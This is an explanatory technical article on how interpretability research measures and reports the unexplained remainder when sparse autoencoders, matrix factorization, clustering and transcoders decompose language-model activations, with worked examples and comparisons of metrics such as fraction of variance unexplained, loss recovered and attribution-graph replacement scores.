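# The unexplained remainder in unsupervised decompositions of neural networks: how it is measured, reported and weighed

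## What is left over when a network's activity is split into parts?

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A language model produces one such list, or vector, at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). In mid-sized open models, each vector has a few thousand entries. The activations hold whatever the model has computed about the text so far, but a reader can't tell from the numbers alone what any of them stands for.

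Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, often decompose each activation vector into simpler parts, called components, which they hope a person can understand one at a time. This never fully succeeds. The remainder is the activity that is missing when the components are added back together, the components whose meaning no one can state, and the data points that fit none of the groups a method finds.

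*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists verifying that a model lacks a capability among the tasks that most need inspection of its internals, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But inspectors can check only the parts of the internals they can interpret, so they could miss a dangerous property in the remainder.

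### Why not read the neurons directly?

The individual entries of the vector, known as neurons, are poor units of meaning, even though they are the most obvious components. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

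The leading explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and the network stores it as a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. If the network stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of the features it overlaps with. This does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once.

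Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) compares the way neurons combine into features to the way letters combine into words, and the way features combine into internal states to the way words combine into sentences. The analogy makes the problem look somewhat easier than it is, because English words are listed in dictionaries but nobody knows a trained network's features beforehand. As Shi and colleagues point out, researchers have to estimate the features, and they use decomposition methods to do it.

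### Three families of decomposition

Most of these methods fit one template. Stack the activation vectors as the rows of a table A. Then look for a table D, whose rows are the components, and a table Z, which records how much of each component goes into each activation, such that

A ≈ ZD.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) shows that the usual unsupervised methods all solve this problem and differ only in the constraints they put on Z and D. The two sides of the formula are only approximately equal, and the remainder is the difference between them.

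Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every number in both tables to be zero or positive:

activations ≈ weights × factors, with no negative entries.

The factors are the components, and the researcher chooses their number in advance. Each activation is a weighted sum of the factors, and because neither the weights nor the factors can be negative, the factors cannot cancel each other out. This makes the result comparatively easy to read. However, the activations of neural networks often contain negative numbers. Barez and colleagues explain that work on networks has therefore mostly used a relaxed version, semi-NMF, which keeps the weights non-negative but lets the factors take either sign.

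A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is itself a small neural network, trained to copy activations through a bottleneck of an unusual kind. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, most of them zero. Each position in that list is a latent. The second half, the decoder, gives every latent a fixed direction dᵢ and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the directions, x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where b is a constant offset. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small:

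‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|.

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the original and the copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with latent activity and is weighted by λ. A higher λ leaves fewer latents active and usually makes the copy worse, so the designers chose to accept some of the error. The penalty also causes what Barez and colleagues call shrinkage. It pushes latent values down even when the latent is the right one for the input, which makes the copy too weak. Newer designs avoid this. One of them, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latent values for each activation.

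The dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with up to about 34 million latents. The average number of latents active per token, known as L0, was below 300, and the dictionaries' copies of the activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance.

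Clustering is the crudest of the three families, and the oldest idea. Each activation goes to a group, and the group's average, or centroid, stands in for it. The most common algorithm, k-means, looks for the grouping that minimises

Σ ‖x − μ(x)‖²,

where μ(x) is the centroid of the group that x belongs to. The user has to fix the number of groups beforehand, as the documentation of the software library scikit-learn notes in scikit-learn's *Clustering* chapter. In terms of the template, each row of Z holds a single 1 and otherwise zeros: one component per activation, and no mixing.

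A decomposition that reconstructs a network's activations less accurately can still give interpretable components. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) compared decomposition methods on image models and reported that non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) gave particularly interpretable components, even though it reconstructed the activations less well than principal component analysis, which chooses perpendicular directions solely by how much variance they capture.

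### Nobody names the parts in advance

All three families are unsupervised, meaning they learn from the activations alone, without labels. Supervised methods work well when researchers already know which properties to look for. To test whether a model represents sentiment, for example, a researcher can collect happy and unhappy sentences and train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a sentence's sentiment from the activations.

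Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, base their case for SAEs on this difference. They review tests in which the concept was known in advance, including 113 classification tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those using the original activations. They think this is because the copy lacks the information left in the remainder, so classifiers have less to work with. They think SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to specify, such as an unexpected property of headlines that predicts clicks.

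Because these methods don't name the concepts beforehand, somebody has to name them afterwards, and no step of the training guarantees that this will be possible. The SAE formula above has a term for accuracy and a term for sparsity, but no term for whether a person can make sense of a latent. The other two formulas also lack a term for whether a person can understand the parts.

Naming the parts is therefore a separate step with its own methods. For SAEs, a common method is to show a language model some texts on which a latent is strongly active and some on which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) similarly uses k-means to cluster the token vectors at each layer of a model trained on computer code, then has GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, label each cluster. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*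 (2026) acknowledges that SAE outputs are still complex and that trained researchers must interpret them carefully.

What is left over may also include concepts that have no human description. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and add that it need not have a natural human description. For example, a network could rely on some regularity in text that no language has a word for. They note that most interpretability research has focused on concepts people readily understand and has done little with the others.

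The components a method finds are also seldom the only ones it could have found. Rocchi and colleagues stress that many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that the size of the error does not show which dictionary is meaningful. NMF can avoid this problem under special conditions, such as when every factor appears alone in at least one data point. An unexplained component might therefore reflect something in the network that people don't understand, or it might come from a dictionary that divides the activations less sensibly than another would.

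### Three kinds of remainder

The word "unexplained" covers three separate things in this literature, and a number for one of them says little about the others.

Reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the components do not reproduce. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write the error for an SAE as x − Sae(x), the activation minus its reconstruction. It is a vector with as many entries as the activation and can be computed exactly for any input. Papers also call it the residual or, by analogy with astronomy, dark matter.

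An unexplained component is one that the method found and that contributes to the reconstruction, but whose meaning nobody has established. It does not show up in the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues give three conditions for a decomposition to be useful: people can interpret when each component is active, people can interpret how it affects later layers, and the components together account for a significant portion of what the layer does. A dictionary can meet the third condition even if a large share of its components fail the first two.

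Unassigned points arise only in clustering, and only with some algorithms. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, use HDBSCAN, which finds tightly packed groups and leaves sparse or ambiguous points outside all of them. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026), a study of the open model Gemma-2-2B, groups concepts by a measure of overlap, requires at least three members per cluster, and does not merge the leftovers into the nearest cluster. Its tables list them with a dash in place of a cluster number. K-means assigns every point to a cluster, so an odd point sits far from its centroid and adds to the reconstruction error instead of being left over.

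Reconstruction error can be eliminated entirely. The method of Bağcı and colleagues, built for image models, replaces one polysemantic neuron with several subunits. It gathers the image regions that activate the neuron most strongly, identifies which neurons in the previous layer were responsible in each case, clusters those patterns, and divides the neuron's incoming weights among one subunit per cluster. The divided weights add up to the original weights, so the subunits add up to the original neuron and the error is zero on every input. This helps anyone who wants to edit a model without damaging it. However, some incoming weights belong to no particular cluster, and the method splits these equally among all the subunits, so the subunits themselves now contain the ambiguity, which the reconstruction error doesn't measure.

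### A worked example

Suppose an activation has three entries, (4, 3, 1), and a dictionary has two directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The best coefficients are 4 and 3, so the copy is (4, 3, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 1).

We can express this in percentages using squared length, the sum of the squared entries. The activation has squared length 16 + 9 + 1 = 26. The two directions and the error are all at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths of the pieces add up to this total, and each piece has its own share. Suppose people understand the first direction but nobody has found a meaning for the second.

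| Piece | Vector | Squared length | Share of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed and understood | (4, 0, 0) | 16 | 61.5% |
| Reconstructed, no explanation | (0, 3, 0) | 9 | 34.6% |
| Reconstruction error | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3.8% |

A paper that reported "96% reconstructed" would be telling the truth: 25 of the 26 units are in the copy. But only 61.5% of the activation is both reconstructed and understood, and the unexplained component is nine times as large as the error. (Published figures more often use the fraction of variance unexplained, which measures distances from the average activation instead of from zero, but the same gap can open there.)

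An SAE with more latents than dimensions cannot have all its directions at right angles, so the components' and error's shares of the squared length need not add up to 100%. If the first direction stays the same and the second becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), the coefficients that rebuild (4, 3, 0) are 1.75 and 3.75, and the error is still exactly (0, 0, 1). The first component on its own has squared length 3.06, or 11.8% of the total, and the second has 14.06, or 54.1%. Another 7.88, or 30.3%, comes from the overlap between them. If the second direction is again the one without an explanation, the share of the activation that is understood depends on how the overlap is assigned, which the mathematics does not determine.

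The two dictionaries score identically on reconstruction. On this one vector, the sparsity penalty of an SAE would favour the overlapping pair, because 1.75 + 3.75 = 5.5 is less than 4 + 3 = 7, but neither sum indicates which pair a person could understand. Unassigned points do not fit into the table because they are a count of data points, not a share of one activation's length. If a clustering study left a tenth of its points outside every group, that tenth could not be added to the 3.8% or the 34.6%.

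## How large is the unexplained part, and why do the measures disagree?

Published figures for the remainder of a single decomposition can differ several-fold because each is a fraction and researchers use different denominators: the variance of the activations, the damage from deleting a layer's output, or the total influence that flows through a diagram of the model's computation. All of these figures measure some consequence of the reconstruction error and leave out the components whose meaning nobody knows.

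### Variance left over

The most common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the error with the spread of the activations around their average. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where x is an activation, x̂ its copy, x̄ the average activation, and E an average over many tokens. Explained variance is one minus this number. An FVU of 0 means a perfect copy, and an FVU of 1 means a copy no better than giving x̄ every time. As *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out, the value can also exceed 1, when the copies lie further from the activations than the average does. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured FVUs between 0.06 and 0.22 for public SAEs on the small Pythia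 language models. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues left up to 0.35.

Papers also use similar names for different formulas. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines explained variance using the variance of the error rather than its mean square, so a reconstruction that is wrong by the same vector on every token gets a perfect score. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses the mean square but divides it by the activations' average squared length, measured from zero. If that average is 100, with 80 from the mean activation and 20 from variance, an average squared error of 5 is 25% of the variance but only 5% of the squared length. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) includes two versions of explained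 variance among its metrics, one labelled as an older, incorrect formula.

Agreeing on the formula doesn't settle the matter, because a few enormous numbers can dominate it. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of the vector at a few token positions. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, 70–99.9% of the variance lay along one direction, the first principal component. Their SAEs copied that direction almost perfectly, so the overall FVU was small however badly they copied the rest. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

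FVU = w × FVU(along the direction) + (1 − w) × FVU(everywhere else).

Their SAEs for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, roughly 890 times the unexplained share of the total. The ratio is much smaller in some public dictionaries. It is about 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2, a collection for Google's Gemma models, and lower in others where normalisation reduces the extreme values. The ratio also depends on which tokens the researchers count. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

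Activations can also vary a lot along a direction the model doesn't use. Shi and colleagues cite a layer whose highest-variance direction had no effect on the output after the first token, although one dictionary had 593 latents for it.

### Damage to the model's predictions

Researchers can instead put the copy back into the model, let the later layers run on it, and check how much worse the model predicts text. They call this splicing. The usual yardstick is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over a text. Lower is better. Loss recovered sets the damage from splicing against the damage from removing the activation altogether:

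loss recovered = (L_removed − L_spliced) / (L_removed − L_original).

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the calculation as three runs of the model: one with the original activations, one with the copies, and one with zeros in their place. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, and *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also use zeros as the baseline. An SAE that outputs only zeros scores 0%, and one that copies the activations perfectly scores 100%.

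The score depends a good deal on the baseline. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the spliced loss is 3.3. If zeroing the activation raises the loss to 10, the score is (10 − 3.3) / (10 − 3.0), or 96%. If replacing the activation with its average raises the loss only to 6, the score is (6 − 3.3) / (6 − 3.0), or 90%. The unexplained share rises from 4% to 10%, even though the dictionary and the 0.3 increase in loss are the same. Shi and colleagues found both conventions in the literature and warn against comparing scores across them.

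There are gentler baselines still. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a part of the network with whichever constant does the least harm. The test was a task in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. For the median part of the network, the damage was only 11.1% of the damage from zeroing, and 33.0% of the damage from averaging. If the 11.1% held in the example above, removing the activation would raise the loss by 0.78 instead of 7, and the same dictionary would score 61%. (That is only an illustration, since the ratio comes from single parts of the network and not from a layer's whole activation.)

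Because the loss is an average, it also reveals little about which tokens the model predicts worse. An increase of 0.3 could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere, or from an increase of 10 on 3% of tokens and no change on the others. The second case would matter a lot to someone looking for a rare behaviour.

Some changes don't affect the loss at all, because it depends only on the token that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole list of probabilities before and after splicing:

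KL = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)],

where P(t) is the original model's probability for token t, Q(t) is the spliced model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Say the original model gives 50% to the correct token, 40% to a second and 10% to a third, and the spliced model swaps the last two. The loss is the same in both cases, but the KL divergence is 0.42. It is zero only if the two lists are identical. A raw value of 0.42 is hard to interpret on its own, however, and evaluators who normalise it by the KL divergence from ablation have to choose a baseline again.

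### Damage expressed as training compute

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, objected to the zero baseline because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even a very poor copy scores high. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4's activations, scored 98.2% on that measure. They preferred to measure the compute needed to train a model to the same loss as the one with the copy inserted. For GPT-4, this was 10% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reports the same result as roughly ten times less compute.

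The same SAE lost 1.8% by one measure and 90% by the other because loss falls very slowly as training compute grows. Suppose that, in some family of models, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. The dictionary that scored 96% and 90% above raises loss from 3.0 to 3.3, which then corresponds to (3.0 / 3.3)²⁰ of the original compute, or about 15%.

The compute measure needs no ablation, but it needs the curve that relates loss to compute, which only people who have trained a series of similar models know. Changing the curve's exponent from −0.05 to −0.1 raises the result from 15% to 39%. The percentage also does not show what the spliced model has lost. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is probably worse at most things, whereas a spliced model could be much worse at a few things that the dictionary copies badly.

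### Influence through a graph

The measures so far apply to one layer at a time. To follow a computation across layers, researchers often use transcoders. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that an SAE reconstructs activations, while a transcoder imitates what an MLP does to its input. In a per-layer transcoder, each latent helps reconstruct the output of one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

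*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model reached its output on one prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the candidate outputs, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. The transcoders copy the model imperfectly, so the graph also has error nodes, which supply the difference. With these nodes the graph reproduces the model's output exactly, but only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so anyone tracing a cause backwards has to stop there.

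To score a graph, Ameisen and colleagues first make all the edge weights positive and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. They collect these weights in a matrix A. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and the matrix

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the strengths of all paths, of every length, between each pair of nodes. Two scores follow from it. The replacement score is the share of end-to-end influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens and never involves an error node. The completeness score is more lenient. It takes the share of each node's direct inputs that comes from latents or tokens, and averages these shares over the graph, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

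The main comparison used an 18-layer language model and 10 million latents for each type of transcoder. The replacement score was 0.37 with per-layer transcoders and 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, so 39% of the weighted path influence still ran through error nodes with the cross-layer transcoder. The completeness score rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

Path length accounts for most of this difference. The replacement score excludes any path that contains an error node, and longer paths are more likely to contain one. Suppose every node gets a share r of its input from latents or tokens. Completeness is then r, and the share of n-step paths that avoid all errors is rⁿ. The average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder, so this model predicts replacement scores of 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60, close to the published 0.37 and 0.61. With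 completeness held at 0.78, shortening the paths to 2.3 steps would raise the predicted score from 0.40 to 0.56. The agreement may be partly luck, since Ameisen and colleagues list the path lengths beside an example graph for one prompt and the scores beside an example graph for another.

Shorter paths are easier to read but not always more faithful to the model. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph had a chain of seven steps in which similar latents reinforced one another, and the cross-layer graph collapsed this chain into latents at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does work through those steps, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. Some of the rise from 0.37 to 0.61 may therefore come from omitting steps rather than explaining them.

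The same cross-layer transcoder has at least four published remainders:

| What researchers measured | Remainder | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | the MLP outputs, averaged over layers |
| 1 − completeness | 20% | nodes' direct inputs, weighted by influence |
| 1 − replacement | 39% | paths from the prompt to the output |
| Changed top prediction | about 50% | test prompts, with every MLP replaced and no error nodes |

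The last row is the hardest test, because errors in early layers feed into later ones without being corrected. The researchers also excluded easy prompts by keeping only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

The 20% and 39% understate the remainder in the graphs people read, because researchers prune the graphs first and count the deleted nodes as error. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes, the default, and 0.58 with 27.

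The scores also take the model's attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph traces the answer "B" back to the token for that option but does not explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. A graph could score 1.0 on both measures without explaining that step.

Attribution graphs assume that the set of active latents stays fixed, but in a top-k SAE a small change can push one latent out and let another in. Li's study tested five public pairs of SAEs on Pythia models and found that zeroing a single latent changed the active set in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, latents that had entered or left the set accounted for 73–84% of the change, measured by squared size. Influence scores computed before such an intervention may therefore predict its effects poorly.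 In a pair of SAEs that keep every positive latent, latents switching on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

### When one measure improves and another gets worse

In 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tried to improve a transcoder for GPT-2 by training it to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, so by that measure the remainder shrank by about 40%. But the unexplained variance hardly changed, going from 0.226 to 0.23, and the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, which implies a slightly larger remainder.

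Skip transcoders, which add a linear map from the MLP's input to its output, had lower reconstruction error than ordinary per-layer transcoders but did not get better replacement scores on GPT-2. The linear map can pass along errors from earlier layers. Everything the map gets right lowers reconstruction error, including the part that came from those earlier errors, but only the part that came from latents counts toward the replacement score.

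*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, has a similar mismatch between measures. It reports 0.7–0.8 explained variance on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with a replacement score of 0.8 and completeness of 0.95. Its transcoders leave more of the variance unexplained than the transcoder in the table above, but less of the path influence. The models and prompts differ, so these figures don't show which transcoders are better.

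Der and colleagues held more constant, comparing SAEs on the same model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using 300 conversations. In one design, half of the latents were trained to reconstruct the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. Its error on individual tokens was slightly higher than a standard SAE's (0.167 against 0.162), but it had the highest replacement and completeness scores. Both scores also rose with conversation length for every design, so a researcher could get a better score from the same dictionary by choosing longer conversations. Der and colleagues suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more latents, but they did not test this.

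### Can one figure be converted into another?

Shi and colleagues found three quantities that the literature calls "dark matter": the share of activation variance that a dictionary fails to reproduce, the share of influence in a set of graphs that runs along paths through error nodes, and the share of prompts tried whose graphs the researchers judged unsatisfying. They argue that one can't be converted into another. Someone who knows that 35% of the variance is missing can't work out how much influence runs through error nodes, because that also depends on where the errors fall and how many steps the paths have. Neither number determines whether a person will find a graph satisfying.

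The measures often move together if the design stays the same. Gao and colleagues found a clean power-law relationship between squared error and KL divergence when they varied only the number of latents and kept the number active per token fixed. Lindsey and colleagues found that reconstruction error and replacement score were highly correlated within one type of transcoder, but that the relationship differed between types. So a team tuning one design can use the measure that is easiest to compute as a rough guide to the others. There is no basis for using the same conversion on a different design, or for ranking two papers' dictionaries when one reports variance and the other reports paths.

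### Reconstructed but not understood

A component can improve every one of these scores even if nobody knows what it means. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a dictionary of unlimited size, with one latent active at a time, could hold a separate entry for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining any of them. The replacement score has the same weakness, because it counts a path in full as long as the path runs through latents, whether or not anyone understands them. If the replacement score were 0.61, each path it counted passed through two latents, and people understood 80% of latents, they could follow only about 0.61 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 39%, of the influence from start to finish.

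Adding up the shares of the components that nobody understands doesn't generally fix this, because the shares of overlapping components can't simply be added, as the worked example in the previous section showed. The reconstruction can also overlap with the error. Suppose an activation has length 4 and its reconstruction has length 3 in the same direction. The squared lengths are 16 for the activation, 9 for the reconstruction and 1 for the error, and the remaining 6 comes from the overlap between the reconstruction and the error. A paper could report that the error is only 6% of the activation's squared length, even though the reconstruction's squared length is just 56% of it.

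Adding up the damage from removing each unexplained latent also wouldn't give the share of the model's behaviour that is unexplained, because much of that damage can depend on which other latents are active. Delisle and Tan found that several latents often rebuild the dominant direction together while their contributions in other directions cancel out, so removing one upsets the cancellation. In four models, deleting only the part of a latent's contribution outside the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the damage from deleting the whole latent.

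## What does the reconstruction error contain, and do larger dictionaries remove it?

Larger dictionaries reduce an SAE's reconstruction error, but each increase in size helps less than the one before, and the fitted curves level off well above zero. Explanations for the error that persists include rare features, structure too spread out for a sparse code, and training failures. Nobody has yet turned the error into a readable list of concepts.

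### How predictable is the error?

Engels and colleagues ran public SAEs for three open language models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

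One regression predicted the error's squared length, ‖x − x̂‖², as a·x, a weighted sum of the activation's entries with fitted weights a. The R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, was between 0.70 and 0.95, with lower values in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, did much worse outside the first few layers.

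A weighted sum can predict the error's squared length exactly in a simplified case. Suppose the error consists of missing features at right angles to one another, and feature i is either absent or present with a fixed strength sᵢ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length is the sum of sᵢ² over the features present. If yᵢ is the direction of feature i, a weighted sum with weights a = Σ sᵢyᵢ gives exactly that number. Noise unrelated to the activation could not be predicted this way. The high R² is therefore consistent with an error made up largely of features that the dictionary has not learned, although real features vary in strength and are not quite at right angles.

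The other regression predicted the error vector itself, using a matrix B chosen to bring Bx as close to x − x̂ as possible. This was much harder, with an R² that ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for SAEs with more latents or more active latents. Engels and colleagues summarise this result as about half of the error vector being predictable. Shi and colleagues caution that this R² is an average that weights each entry of the vector equally, however much it varies, so it need not equal the predictable share of the error's total variance.

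Researchers can also predict the error without being able to interpret it. If an SAE returned exactly 90% of every activation x, the error would be 0.1x, and a matrix with 0.1 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere would predict it perfectly without showing which concepts were missing. For Gemma 2 9B, B has 3,584 × 3,584 entries, about 12.8 million, and a researcher can use it without understanding any of them.

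Engels and colleagues checked whether B was only correcting for reconstructions that were too short. In Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, the reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations. If B only made up for this, Bx would point the same way as x, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

### Linear and nonlinear error

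The regression splits the error into the linear error, Bx, and the nonlinear error, which is what remains after subtracting Bx. These names describe what a linear predictor captures and misses. Shi and colleagues point out that the nonlinear error may include more than features the network stores nonlinearly.

To see whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ, Engels and colleagues took an SAE from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 latents and roughly 60 active per token, for which the two parts were about equal in size. They trained a new SAE on each part until it stopped improving. The FVU was about 0.54 for the linear error and 0.59 for the nonlinear error. The linear error was easier to decompose, but both new SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained, so a second dictionary trained on the error still has a large error.

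They also compared how interpretable the new latents were. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, described each of 1,000 random latents per SAE and used the description to predict whether the latent would be active on other texts. Its predictions were about 5 percentage points better for latents from the linear error than for those from the nonlinear error. The gap is modest and comes from a single original SAE. But across 329 SAEs, the size of the nonlinear error was harder to predict than the size of the linear error, which again suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

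When the researchers added either part back to the copy and ran the later layers, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three ingredients:

error = absent features + dense structure + introduced error.

Absent features could have had a latent but don't. Dense structure is variation spread over too many directions for a few latents to express. Introduced error comes from mistakes in the strengths and directions of the features the SAE learned. Linear error is expected to be mostly absent features and dense structure, and nonlinear error to be mostly introduced error.

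They tested this on artificial activations with known components. They used an SAE's outputs as activations, added random noise to imitate dense structure, and passed the result through the SAE again. In some tests they also added noise to the new output to imitate introduced error. The estimate of dense structure correlated at 0.98 with the noise added before the second pass, and the estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added after it. But the method failed when they built the artificial activations from random vectors, even without noise. Their account of the two parts therefore depends on the unlearned features resembling the learned ones, which is hard to check.

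### Does the error level off?

When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, a plain power law described the error poorly. The fit improved substantially when they added a constant:

error = c × n^(−α) + e,

where n is the number of latents and e is the error that would remain however large n became. They had not been sure that e should be above zero. One explanation they suggested was that activations contain some unstructured noise.

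To test SAEs on such noise, Shi and colleagues trained them on random Gaussian vectors with as many dimensions as the activations of GPT-2 small. The error fell as a power of dictionary size, with an exponent of roughly −0.04 for the Gaussian vectors and −0.26 for the real activations. Doubling the dictionary therefore cuts the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on real activations. Halving the error would take about 14 times as many latents for real activations and about 33 million times as many for noise. If an activation contains both structure and noise, the structured part of the error shrinks first, and the curve then looks almost flat.

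The constant also depends on how many latents may be active at once. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, it is e^(−1.32) × k^(−0.085), where k is the number of active latents. The constant is therefore an FVU of 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.17 for 256, so part of the apparent limit in the activations comes from the sparsity the researchers chose. With 16 million latents and 50 active, the formula gives a total error of 0.27, of which the constant makes up 0.19. The formula holds only when k is small, because copying the activations becomes trivial as k approaches their number of dimensions.

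Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B that had about 60 active latents:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317),

where width is the number of latents.

| Latents | Part that shrinks | Constant | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.186 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.186 | 0.25 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.186 | 0.22 |
| 1 billion | 0.004 | 0.186 | 0.19 |

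On this curve, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 latents to a million explains about 0.09 more of the variance, and increasing it from a million to a billion explains only another 0.03. The largest public SAE at this layer has about a million latents, so the last row is an extrapolation by a factor of a thousand.

The constant itself is an extrapolation too. Consider a curve that has no constant but includes a slowly falling term with the exponent from the Gaussian test:

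FVU = 0.372 × width^(−0.04) + 12.8 × width^(−0.555).

A curve that eventually falls to zero stays within about 0.001 of the published curve between 16,384 latents and a million, so it is hard to tell the two curves apart from measurements in that range. At a billion latents it gives 0.16 instead of 0.19. The measurements show that much of the error will remain in any dictionary of a practical size, but they don't prove that some of it is impossible to remove.

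At this layer, and at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the improvement came from the linear error. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents stayed the same. At four other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, though few SAEs were available there. Small and large SAEs also erred on much the same tokens, so if a small dictionary reconstructs activations poorly on some kind of text, a larger one probably will too.

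There is little evidence about most other layers. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models, but only six layers had enough different dictionary sizes to fit a constant. Error fell with dictionary size at different rates in different layers, so a curve from one layer is a poor guide to the others. The SAEs of different sizes had also received different amounts of training, so the curves partly reflect training budgets.

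### Rare features

Part of the error comes from features that are too rare to have a latent in the dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from one long fixed list. They prove that, under some conditions on the data, a dictionary too small for the whole list will recover the most common features, and more of them as it grows. A dictionary with m latents is sure to recover a feature that is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common.

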